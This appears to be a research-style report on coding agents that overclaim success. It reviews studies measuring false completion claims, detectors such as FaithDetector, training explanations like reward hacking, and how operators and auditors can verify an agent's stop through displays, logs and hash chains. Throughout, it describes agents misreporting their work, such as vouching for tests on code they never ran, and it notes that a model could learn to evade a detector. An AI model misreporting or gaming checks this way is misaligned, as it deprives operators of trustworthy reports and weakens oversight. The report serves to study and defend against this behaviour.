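The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and the surviving records were not enough to settle every claim in the random sample. Yang, He and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of that sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

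Dealing with an admitted false claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the pauses before the user's next message, so they don't measure the developer's effort. They include time spent on repairs and unfinished work, some of which the developer would have needed even after an honest report.

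Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample of messages from other sessions. Part of this difference may come from the broken software itself.

### Can another model catch the false claims?

Yang, He and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the transcript. Their taxonomy guides the comparison. For example, the detector checks whether a test result came from the version the agent describes. It doesn't see any later complaint or admission. For a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

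The researchers tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.9% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The baseline found only 59.7%, with a precision of 78.8%. A common way to combine precision P and recall R is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

FaithDetector's F1 score was 88.9% on unfaithful claims and 97.2% on faithful claims. The average of the two, called macro-F1, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.7 to 15.5 percentage points.

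In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the false claim and the baseline did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had never looked for the file, although the command normally creates it.

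An operator could use such a detector to decide which claims to check first, but it would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight. The measured accuracy depends on the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector. They also warn against carelessly using the detector as a training signal, since a model could learn to evade it.

### Claims of success and admissions of failure

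Whether a final report can be taken as a record of what the agent checked depends partly on whether it claims success or admits a problem. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create, extend or improve other AI agents. They compared 61 final reports, 42 from the creation tasks and 19 from the optimization tasks, with the records of the work. A failure on hidden cases didn't by itself count against a report.

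Nine reports conflicted with the records, six on creation and three on optimization. All nine were among the 40 in which the agent claimed to have finished. In the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and none of these conflicted with the records. An operator might reasonably be more sceptical of a claim of success than of an admission of failure, although 21 reports are too few to show that admissions are always accurate.

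In four of the six contradicted creation reports, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The parser run had the same problem, but GPT-5.6 Sol's claim about the final version was more explicit.

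These coding agents were extending other agents, which could also misreport their work. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered a product, the product reported outcomes that contradicted its own logs or state. One reported applying a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all.

In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used a stricter standard of truth, agents wrote code to control a simulated robot and could end an attempt by claiming success or failure. The researchers call a success claim an overclaim if a hidden check finds that the task failed, even if the agent made an honest mistake. Their figures therefore measure how well an agent judges its results, not whether its report matches its transcript.

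| Model | Successful attempts, of 75 | Correct claims | False claims of success | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 68 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 37 | 50 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 | 18 | 19 | 38 |

More than half of Gemini's 37 explicit claims were false claims of success. GPT-6 Astra made three such claims, partly because it failed less often. It also made them in a smaller share of its failed attempts, 15% (3 of 20) compared with Gemini's 32% (19 of 60). The two models ran in different harnesses, which may explain some of the difference.

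An agent can also make few false claims because it rarely reports at all. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim, but it ended 70 of its 75 attempts without making any claim, nearly always because it had reached a budget limit.

### What might make agents overclaim?

Anthropic and OpenAI both look for this behaviour in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Both companies have since released newer models, which could do this more or less often.

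Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations, both about training. One is specification gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking. If a grader sees only a convincing final report, it may reward incomplete work that looks finished, and it may even give a lower score to an agent that discloses a gap.

The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, it earns the same rewards whether it is learning to finish the work or to report it finished. The difference appears only when a task is so long or tedious that claiming to have finished takes much less effort than finishing.

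OverclaimBench tests neither explanation. The most direct support comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang, He and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates an environment learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from a model judge without making its predictions more accurate. These cases show that training can reward the appearance of success, but they don't show that this caused the false claims in the file reviews.

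Lack of capability doesn't seem to fully explain the misleading reports. When a review was incomplete, the more capable Claude and GPT models were about as likely to mislead as the less capable ones in the same family, though this comparison covers only three models per family.

OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This doesn't show whether the training helped, because there is no comparable model without it. The training may have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a feasible one.

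## What can an operator see of the checks behind a stop?

If an agent can misreport its own checks, the operator needs another way to see them. The code is little help because, as *Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"* (Martinelli, 2026) points out, the repository doesn't record whether the checks ran and passed during the session. In the parser run, the operator would need to see that the edit at step 9 came after the test run at step 7.

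Coding agents show some of this information by default and some only after a key press or a command. The rest is in files or output streams that the operator has to ask for.

### Verdicts and reasons in Claude Code

While a `/goal` is active, Claude Code shows how long the goal has been running and prints each of the evaluator's verdicts in the transcript. The operator can press Ctrl+O to see the reason for a verdict. In the login migration, the operator might see "not yet met" twice and then "met", but would have to press Ctrl+O to learn that the evaluator had relied on the line "25 passed".

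Typing `/goal` alone opens a status view. According to Anthropic, it shows the condition, the running time, the number of turns evaluated, the tokens spent and the evaluator's latest reason. Once the agent has achieved the goal, Anthropic lists the same items except the reason. If the operator resumes a session with an unfinished goal, the time, turn and token counts restart from zero, so they cover only part of the work.

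None of these fields identifies the version of the code that the tests ran on. The operator has to work that out from the order of edits and test runs in the transcript.

Operators can also run Claude Code non-interactively, for example from a script, with the option `-p`. By default, this mode prints only the agent's final response when the loop ends, so Anthropic warns that a run with a long goal can look stuck. Adding `--output-format stream-json --verbose` prints each message as the run proceeds. An operator who saves only the default output of an overnight job has the agent's own report but none of the verdicts or test results behind it.

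Claude Code's focus view similarly hides the agent's work except for its final message. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.101 made the agent write more self-contained summaries for this view. These summaries help a busy operator, but they are still the agent's account of its own work.

The transcript can also mislead if it shortens a command. Before version 2.1.113, released on 17 April, it sometimes showed only part of a multi-line command that began with a comment. A command that began "# run all tests" could have done something else on the hidden lines. Anthropic's release note describes the change as closing a way to spoof the display.

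Work by subagents is easy to miss because it happens outside the main conversation. On 3 November, Anthropic added a notice for cases where auto mode's check gives no answer on a subagent's tool call. Previously, the main view didn't show this. On 6 November, it added a row to the `/tasks` list that lets the operator reopen subagents that finished earlier in the session.

### Goal states in Codex and session logs in Copilot

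According to OpenAI's *Codex app commands*, the Codex app shows a goal's progress in a row above the message box, with buttons to pause, resume, edit or clear the goal. In the terminal program, `/goal` displays the current goal. *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (2026), a guide to version 0.128, lists five states the terminal can show: pursuing, paused, achieved, unmet and budget-limited.

*Goal Mode* (2026) explains that "achieved" records the agent's own assessment, though the word may sound like a test result. The OpenAI guide describes no separate display of the audit behind that assessment. The commands and their output are in the thread, where the operator can look for them.

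An operator can also ask for this information in the goal. One of OpenAI's sample goals includes an instruction to record, between iterations, what the agent changed, what the benchmark showed and what the agent should try next. This record makes the run easier to follow, although the agent writes it.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers, and its operator follows it through a session log. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and validate them. An overview also shows the agent's progress, token use and session length. In a terminal, `gh agent-task view --log` prints the log, and adding `--follow` streams it live.

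Since March, each commit by the cloud agent has also carried a permanent link to its session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). This helps establish which version was checked, because a commit identifies an exact state of the code. If Copilot had done the parser run, a colleague could follow the link from the delivered commit to the log, but would still have to read the log to find out whether any tests ran after the last edit.

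By default, anyone with access to the repository can view a cloud session, and users can archive it but not delete it. Sessions on a user's own machine start out private, and users can delete them. A colleague investigating a failure a month later may therefore find the full log of a cloud run but no log of a local one.

Operators can also ask questions about a long log to save time reading it. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) announced in June that the chat assistant can fetch the log of the agent's work on a pull request and answer questions about what changed, what the agent validated and why. The answer is a model's summary of the log, so it can point the operator to the right test run but could also contain mistakes of its own.

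Users of Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding environment, may have similar difficulties. In the forum post *From IDE to Black Box*, one user complains that an update made file changes and terminal commands harder to follow, and asks for clearer diffs and visible commands. One person's experience is weak evidence about the product, but many Claude Code users had made much the same complaint in February 2026.

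### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to list each file that the agent read, with the number of lines. Version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the names. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) traces the protest against this change to a blog post by Yoshi, *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* (2026). The post set off a long argument on the programming forum Hacker News after a user submitted it there on 11 February.

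Many users wanted to see the file names so that they could correct the agent early. One chief technology officer said that files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of a business. After watching which files the agent opened for a few seconds, this user could safely move on to another task. Another user said that interrupting the agent to supply missing context had saved thousands of tokens. A third stopped the agent when it began searching the whole directory tree for something that compaction had removed from its history.

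File names are also useful after a run. In the login migration, an operator could tell from a list of the files the agent had read, but not from a count, that it never opened the password-reset page. Smyth and colleagues used the same kind of information to catch agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, which documents an unofficial patch that restores the names, argues that leaving them out makes a session's history harder to skim.

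A user who relies on a screen reader had a more serious objection. This user has to listen to the output line by line and can't skip unneeded text as sighted users can. The change left a choice between "no information" and "all information", because the verbose mode that restored the file names also displayed subagent transcripts and the model's reasoning.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied as bcherny that the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds when Anthropic released it, but now often ran for minutes, hours or days. He wrote that terminals have little space and only one font size, that some are slow, and that users had complained of too much output. He therefore wanted to show the most relevant information first and the rest on request. Anthropic had tried the design internally for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, but he gave no figures.

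Several users rejected the point about slow terminals, saying that terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades. One suggested opening the full output in a pager, a standard program for scrolling through long text. Another asked what useful information a line such as "Read 4 files" gives. Boris Cherny answered that the display should still give some sense of what the model was doing, and that later versions might hide more as trust in the models grew.

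Showing a count instead of file names is hard to defend on either side's reasoning. The count takes up a line of the terminal, but the operator can't use it to tell whether the agent is looking in the right place. A few file names would take little more room, so lack of space doesn't explain why they were removed.

In response to the complaints, Cherny changed verbose mode to show file paths but not the model's reasoning or hook output, which users now had to press Ctrl+O to see. He also promised to remove full subagent output from verbose mode in the next release. But several users didn't realize the mode had changed and kept rejecting it as too noisy. Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it.

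Another developer built claude-devtools, a free program that reconstructs file reads, edits and searches from the session logs Claude Code was already saving on the user's computer.

Anthropic changed the controls again in version 2.1.110, from 15 April. Ctrl+O now switches only between the normal and the verbose transcript, and a separate command, `/focus`, opens the focus view. The default display of file reads seems to have stayed the same. According to the patch's documentation, from about June, file names appear as a hint during a read, and only the count remains afterwards. Anthropic doesn't mention this display in its additions and changes for 30 October to 10 November, so the current version probably still shows the count, although a release between June and 30 October could have changed it.

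### A monitor that looks for outdated tests

AgentMon Live, which the security company Codenotary released in November 2026, is a free, open-source program that shows an agent's activity in a web dashboard. Before the agent finishes, the program's Done Gate searches the recorded session for failed or outdated tests, unfinished tasks and failures by subagents. If it finds any, it prompts Claude Code to complete the work or explain what remains. An optional second model judges whether the agent's response answers the original request.

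These are the company's descriptions, as reported by FOSS Force, a news site that discloses Codenotary's sponsorship. If they are accurate, the gate should flag the parser run at step 12, because the latest passing test is older than the latest edit. But the gate relies on recorded activity, so it could miss an unrecorded edit.

The only results also come from Codenotary. In one user's two-day trial across nine projects, the gate sent work back 59 times, and in 12 of those cases the agent did substantial further work. In one case it finished a production deployment it had left incomplete, and in another it rebuilt software whose source code had changed since the last build.

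This suggests that the gate can catch real problems, but it doesn't show how accurate the gate is. In the other 47 cases, the agent may have made a small but necessary correction, explained what was left, or repeated checks on finished work. Codenotary also doesn't report how often the gate let unfinished work through.

A second release added support for Codex and for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division, as Hall (2026) reported on 20 November in *AgentMon Live Widens Its Watch to Codex and Kiro*. *Codenotary expands AgentMon Live to track AI coders* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a single view that lists model activity, shell commands, file operations and hooks in chronological order. It is also meant to flag reports of success that the available evidence doesn't support. Such a list would let an operator see the late edit in the parser run without reading the whole conversation.

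### Where to look in each product

The table shows where an operator can find out who decided to stop and what the agent had checked. The AgentMon Live row is based on the maker's description.

| Product | Who decided the stop | Which check ran | On which version of the code | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with `/goal` | The evaluator's verdict, in the transcript | The agent's commands, in the transcript | No field in the status view; compare the order of edits and tests | Command output in the transcript; the evaluator's reason after Ctrl+O |
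| Claude Code with `-p` | Not in the default output; verdicts need the fuller record | Only what the final response mentions, unless the operator turns on streaming | Same | Same |
| Codex with a goal | The goal's state, which the working model sets when it reports success | Commands in the thread | No field in the goal display; compare the order of events | Command output in the thread |
| Copilot cloud agent | The session log | The session log | The commit identifies the delivered version; compare it with the log | The session log |
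| AgentMon Live | Model activity and hooks, in the dashboard's event list | Shell commands and verification results, in the dashboard | The Done Gate looks for tests older than the latest changes | The dashboard |

With all three coding agents, the hardest thing for an operator to check is which version of the code a test covered. The operator can usually find the test and its result, but then has to work out whether the agent changed anything after the test ran.

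### What a short summary should include

Cherny's concern about too much output is reasonable for a run's tool calls. There can be hundreds of them, and an operator who tries to read them all may overlook the one that matters. But a run has only one final stop, and the main facts about it fit in a few lines.

Anthropic already treats missing detail as a problem when an operator has to approve an action. Since 30 October, operators have been unable to approve a call from the "Recently blocked" list in `/permissions` unless they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a terminal too short to show it. Accepting an agent's finished work is also a decision, and can matter more than approving one command.

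For the parser run, a useful default summary might look like this:

| Item | Summary |
|---|---|
| Ended by | The agent, with the submit tool |
| Last check | All 40 tests, passed at step 7 |
| Version tested | A |
| Version delivered | B, edited at step 9 |
| Checks still to run on the delivered version | All 40 tests |
| Agent's report | "All 40 tests pass" |

The harness should use its own record to fill in every line of the summary except the last, which holds the agent's report. If the agent wrote the whole summary, it could repeat a mistake from its report in the other lines. With the report below the recorded facts, the operator can compare the two at a glance, and someone using a screen reader would have only six short lines to listen to.

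The harness must also be able to identify which commands count as checks. Yang and colleagues found that one model rarely ran recognizable test commands and instead used its own scripts. Operators can avoid this problem by naming the required checks before the run, as they would for an evidence gate. The summary can then list a required check as missing, even if the agent never mentions it.

A record of the commands an agent ran won't show every gap in its checks. OpenAI's guide to goals suggests that research reports list each claim with its evidence, status and remaining uncertainty. A coding agent could similarly list gaps in its report, such as "no test covers empty input", but there may be others it doesn't list.

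The summary for the parser run would show a version mismatch even if the agent had only renamed a variable at step 9. The operator can read that line in a moment and decide whether to rerun the tests. A gate that sends the agent back after every such edit uses more time and tokens, but it also protects an operator who doesn't read the summary.

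## What must a log record so that a stop can be explained later?

An operator who accepts or rejects the parser fix on the same day may need only a six-line summary, but a colleague investigating a crash a month later needs the evidence behind it. By then, somebody may have changed the tests, the stopping script or the model's settings, so the log has to preserve them as they were when the agent stopped.

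### From an auditor's questions to log fields

| The auditor's question | What the log must hold | Why a simpler entry fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what ended the run? | Who proposed the stop, who accepted it, and the harness's own status label | "Success" may only mean that the model's last reply contained no tool call |
| Under which goal and limits? | The wording of the goal at that moment, the budgets, and the version of any Stop hook | The operator can edit all of these later |
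| On what evidence? | The full command, exit code and output of each check, and any evaluator's verdict with the text it was based on | "Tests passed" doesn't identify the tests |
| About which version of the code? | A fingerprint of the files at each step and at delivery | A commit identifier doesn't cover edits that the agent hasn't committed |
| What did nobody check? | A list of required checks, fixed before the run | A check that never ran leaves no entry |

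A reader could answer most of these questions from the record Jarmak proposes. For the whole run, it identifies the task, the versions of the model and its configuration, and the starting state. Each step has eight fields: the actor, its inputs, the intended action, the tool request, the tool response, the resulting state, the verification outcome and the terminal status.

In the log entry for step 7 of the parser run, the actor is the model, and its inputs are the history it received and version A of the code. The intent is to test the model's edit. The request is the test command, and the response is exit code 0 with the text "40 passed". The resulting state is still version A, the verification outcome is a pass, and the terminal status shows that the command finished.

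Jarmak recommends making each logged step the smallest unit in which one actor receives a defined input and produces something that another component uses. If the harness instead logged steps 5 to 9 as a single entry, an auditor would find two edits and a passing test but couldn't tell which came last.

The input field is easy to neglect, but an auditor needs it to explain a wrong verdict from Claude Code's `/goal` evaluator. It records the text that the evaluator received, which may be shorter than the full transcript if the harness had compacted the conversation.

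Timestamps alone are also not enough when several subagents work at once. A subagent may report a passing test at 10:05 on files that it copied at 9:50, before another subagent changed the originals. Jarmak therefore wants each step to refer to the state it started from.

The evidence for this design is mostly argument and experience. Jarmak cites two practitioners who found such records useful, but she acknowledges that their accounts aren't controlled evidence of an improvement.

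### Observations and interpretations

Suppose an agent runs `pytest | tail -5` to see only the last five lines of its test results. By default, the shell returns the exit code of the last command in the pipeline, `tail`, so the code is 0 even when tests fail. If the agent then writes "exit code 0, so all tests pass", it has reported the exit code correctly, but its conclusion may be false.

Jarmak argues that a log should give observations and interpretations separate types. The exit code is an observation because it came from the environment, while the agent's statement about the tests is an interpretation. If both are logged under a general type such as "message", a reader may take the agent's statement for a fact. With separate types, an auditor can set the statement aside, look at the command and its output, and notice the `tail`.

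An evaluator's verdict is also an interpretation, even though it comes from a second model and the harness acts on it. The log can record as a fact that the evaluator returned "met", but this does not establish that the condition was met.

The log should record a stop hook's exit code and the harness's response to it as separate entries. Claude Code lets the agent stop when a hook returns 1, so a log that contains only "hook finished, agent stopped" would look the same whether the hook returned 1 or the check succeeded.

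*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent whose database stores the raw output of each failed test that led to a code change in one table and the model's explanation of the cause in another. Both tables refer to the affected code and the round of repair. The harness takes the failure text directly from the tool, so the model can't reword it.

A typical TraceCoder database took up only 52 to 68 kilobytes, and the largest, from a run of about two hours, took up 480 kilobytes. But the 30 tasks were short programming exercises, and logs of work on a real repository would be much larger. TraceCoder's history tables also focus on failures, because its purpose is to explain why a line of code changed. An auditor explaining a stop needs the passing results too, since they are usually the agent's reason for stopping.

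### A stop record for the parser run

The harness can put the most important entries in a short stop record and leave the full output in the step records. The example below assumes that the operator named the 40 tests as a required check but did not configure the harness to enforce it.

```
run           parser-run (record format 1)
goal          "Fix the crash on empty input"
limits        none
required      all 40 tests pass
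proposed by   model, with the submit tool, step 12
accepted by   harness, without a check
delivered     version B

OBSERVED
step 5        edit     original -> A
step 7        tests    on A: exit code 0, "40 passed"
step 9        edit     A -> B

STATED
step 11       model    "all 40 tests pass"

DERIVED
all 40 tests on version B: no result
```

The log shows the untested edit because its only test result is for version A and the delivered code is version B. A program can produce the last line, which records that the delivered code was untested, by comparing the two versions' fingerprints.

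A fingerprint can identify a version but can't restore it, so the auditor needs a saved copy of each version. The auditor could then compare A with B and rerun the tests to find out whether the edit at step 9 renamed a variable or brought back the crash.

The record also doesn't show why the model didn't run the tests again. An investigator could ask the model, but Jarmak distinguishes re-evaluating a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a reason afterwards. For such gaps, she advises treating each question that investigators can't answer from the log as a defect in the log, and adding the smallest field that would have let them answer it.

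### Session files and their summaries

Claude Code and Codex already save much of this material in session files, which store one event per line in JSONL format. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory used both agents on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves in fusion energy systems. The developers kept the session files with the code or linked them to the pull request, so that a later reader could match the agent's work to the resulting commits, which numbered about 70 in one of the two projects.

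A session file usually contains the commands, their output and the agent's closing message. In Claude Code, it also contains the `/goal` verdicts. Products differ in what they leave out. Copilot CLI, for example, does not save the `session.idle` event.

Raw session files are long and hard to read, but having a model summarize them can hide why the agent stopped. In May 2026, Bhave and colleagues reported that AI-written summaries of their logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". They give no examples or counts and worked on only two projects, so their finding shows that this happens but not how often. "The agent edited the parser and all 40 tests passed" would be a fair summary of the parser run, but it leaves out the one fact that matters for explaining the stop.

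Bhave and colleagues suggest using the repository's file of standing instructions to tell the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts. This may help, but they also found that agents overlooked instructions in that file during long sessions, which are the ones people most need summarized. It is safer to keep the raw log and use the summary only to find the right place in it.

One recommended way to save the raw log is a pre-commit hook, a script that git runs before it stores a commit. The script copies the session file into the commit, so the agent doesn't have to remember to do it. But if the agent makes the last commit itself, the script copies the log before the agent writes its closing message and stops, so the stored copy lacks the stop decision. Copying the file again after the session ends would fix this.

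### What hooks and OpenTelemetry capture

A Stop hook is a convenient place to write a stop record. Its script can calculate the fingerprint of the files, run or look up the required checks, and save the result. But Claude Code skips the hook after interruptions and failed model calls, so a log that relies only on Stop hooks would miss some of the endings that most need explaining. The separate `StopFailure` hook can record the failed calls, and the harness has to record the interruptions.

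Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records of what software does as it runs. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. If every agent used the same attribute names, an auditor could read logs from different products with one tool.

The field names for logging AI agents are not yet settled. OpenTelemetry has moved its generative-AI conventions to a new repository (*Moved*). In August 2026, TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, said the conventions there were still in development and so far offered a common vocabulary, "not a finished schema".

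In OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attribute that looks most like a stop reason is `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, which lists the reasons the model stopped generating tokens, such as "stop" and "length". It describes the end of one reply, so a run with a hundred model calls can produce a hundred of these values. Even the last one doesn't show whether the agent gave up or thought it had finished the task.

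OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called `invoke_agent` that covers a whole run. If the run ends in an error, the span must include the error type, so an auditor could recognize a failed connection. But a run that completed its task and a run that ended with the agent reporting a locked file could still look identical, because the list of generative-AI attributes has no entry for the reason a run ended. The list also has no entry for the version of the code.

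The conventions cover evaluator verdicts better, with attributes for the name of an evaluation, its score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. A `/goal` verdict of "not yet met" would fit in the label, and the reason "six tests in test/auth still fail" would fit in the explanation. The standard only defines these attributes, so the harness or another program has to fill them in.

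Logs from older software may have no place for an evaluator's verdict. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the evaluation event arrived in version 1.38 of OpenTelemetry's conventions. OpenTelemetry tells makers of software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old format by default and to offer the newer one as an option. An auditor who finds no verdict in an export therefore can't conclude that no evaluator ran. Jarmak recommends that every log include the version of its format, so that a reader can tell whether an event never happened or the format couldn't record it.

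Message contents are also optional in these exports. Without them, the log may show that the agent ran a command at step 7 but not that the output was "40 passed". Even when the contents are included, the exporting software may shorten them.

Jarmak's solution is to use the shared names where they exist and add documented fields for the rest. To explain a stop, a team would have to add fields for at least the reason the run ended, the fingerprint of the files for each check, and the fingerprint of the delivered code.

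### Agent Beacon and GitLab's session audit

Two newer products gather records from several agents in one place. Help Net Security's June 2026 article *Agent Beacon* describes one of them, an open-source program by Asymptote Labs. The program sets up OpenTelemetry export for Claude Code and Codex, installs hooks for Cursor, and converts everything it collects into one event log with a common format. For Cursor, the events cover sessions, prompts, tool use, commands, approvals and file edits.

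An auditor could probably find the late edit in the parser run from the order of commands and file edits. The events that Help Net Security lists include neither a reason for stopping nor an evaluator's verdict, so the auditor would have to infer both. Agent Beacon also doesn't monitor processes, so if a test command rewrote a source file, the log would show the command but might not show the change.

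Labels such as `FINISHED` mean different things in different harnesses, so converting them all to "completed" in a common format would erase the difference. The log should keep the original label beside the common one.

GitLab, which hosts code repositories, has an AI Governance Dashboard in beta that covers its own agents as well as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Hooks collect the Claude Code sessions, and a background job sends those from Codex and Cursor every 30 minutes. For sessions with GitLab's own agents, an auditor can see the developer's prompt, the tools and outside tool servers the agent used, the model, and the project it changed. They can also download a copy as evidence or send the events to a security monitoring system.

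An auditor can use these fields to answer GitLab's questions, such as who ran an agent and whether the company had approved it. GitLab's announcement doesn't include a stop reason, test result or evaluator verdict, and it identifies the project but not the exact version of the code. For the parser run, the dashboard could show who started the agent and that it called a test tool. The auditor would have to look for anything about version B in the session's details, which may not include it.

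### What to keep and what to remove

A complete log can contain passwords, customer data and private source code, because the agent may read any of them. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, tool arguments and tool results may all hold sensitive information. Storing session files in the repository, as the Idaho team did, increases the exposure. If a tool prints a password, everyone who copies the repository receives it, and the password stays in the repository's history even if the file is deleted.

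Deleting everything makes an audit impossible. Jarmak recommends restricting access to some fields, encrypting others, and permanently removing secrets. The log should then mark what has been withheld or removed. If the output of the test at step 7 is missing, an auditor needs to know whether somebody withheld it or the harness never saved it, because withheld output may still be available on request.

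Agent Beacon records everything by default, but its users can leave out prompts, command output or the text of code changes. An auditor needs the prompts to know the agent's goal, and the command output to see a result such as "40 passed", because without that output the log may show only an exit code.

Logs also record what people do. GitLab links each agent to the developer behind it, and a developer's prompts may reveal mistakes, working hours or opinions about colleagues. Jarmak notes that a central store of such records gives considerable power to whoever can read it. Justin D'Souza, the head of Asymptote Labs, told Help Net Security that developers must be able to trust their employer to use the data responsibly, and said he plans to let organizations limit who can see it.

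Raw logs accumulate, but storage is a smaller problem. Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping full logs of recent work and compressed or simplified logs of older work. Compression is harmless if it preserves every entry, but simplification could remove the same decisions that their AI-written summaries obscured.

A team could instead set different retention periods for different records. The stop record for the parser run is a few lines long and contains little sensitive information apart from the goal and the agent's report, so the team could keep it for years. It could delete the raw conversation much sooner. It would have to keep versions A and B for as long as anyone might need to rerun the tests.

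### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) grew out of an international meeting on AI safety in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and the third is auditability.

The companion report places auditability under design and development, along with least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and traceable identity. Legibility and human oversight come later, under operation and monitoring. This grouping fits the parser run, where the operator can decide to look more closely at any time but can't recover fingerprints that the harness didn't save during the run.

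The principle has no legal force, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the practices and evidence are much more mature for some of their ten principles than for others. The main shared standard for logging coding agents has no field for recording why a run ended, so this kind of logging seems to be at an early stage.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and by the organization that uses the system. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

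These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law entered into force on 27 July.

An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system's status depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, but not software development. An agent that fixes a parser is therefore not high-risk merely because it works autonomously or could make expensive mistakes.

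Whether an agent is high-risk can depend on how it is used. An agent that a company used as a safety component in running an electricity grid could qualify. If an agent only writes code for a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the logging duty applies to the finished system. Article 11 and Annex IV still require the provider to document how it developed that system, and session logs could help with this. A model that used the logs to rate developers could itself be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

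Even where Article 12 applies, it wouldn't guarantee that a stop can be explained later. It requires specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it states what the logs are for and lets the provider choose the fields. A provider could plausibly comply without recording which version of the code a test result came from.

Some teams face stricter rules from their own industry. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities. Bhave and colleagues interpret the standard's clauses on verification and testing as a reason to keep session logs under version control, but its software rules assume human developers and don't explicitly require this. An auditor may ask such a team for the agent's logs long before December 2027.

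## How can a reader tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

Suppose the operator of the parser run hands over the log a month later, and the log contains a passing test on version B. That entry seems to justify the stop, but somebody could have added or changed it the week before.

A log can be wrong in three ways. Somebody may have changed an entry, for example by replacing "version A" with "version B" in the test result from step 7. An entry, such as the edit at step 9, may be missing because somebody deleted it or the harness never wrote it. The harness may also have written a false entry, for example by copying a test result from the agent's message when no test had run. A method that detects changed entries may not detect missing or false ones.

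### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the input gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software that keeps the log calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

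h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the content of entry i, and h_(i-1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value such as a row of zeros. Three entries of the parser run could look like this, with invented hashes of four characters instead of the usual 64:

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
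|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 7: tests on version A, 40 passed | 0000 | 7c41 |
| 2 | Step 9: edit from version A to version B | 7c41 | e09b |
| 3 | Step 12: model submits version B | e09b | 52d8 |

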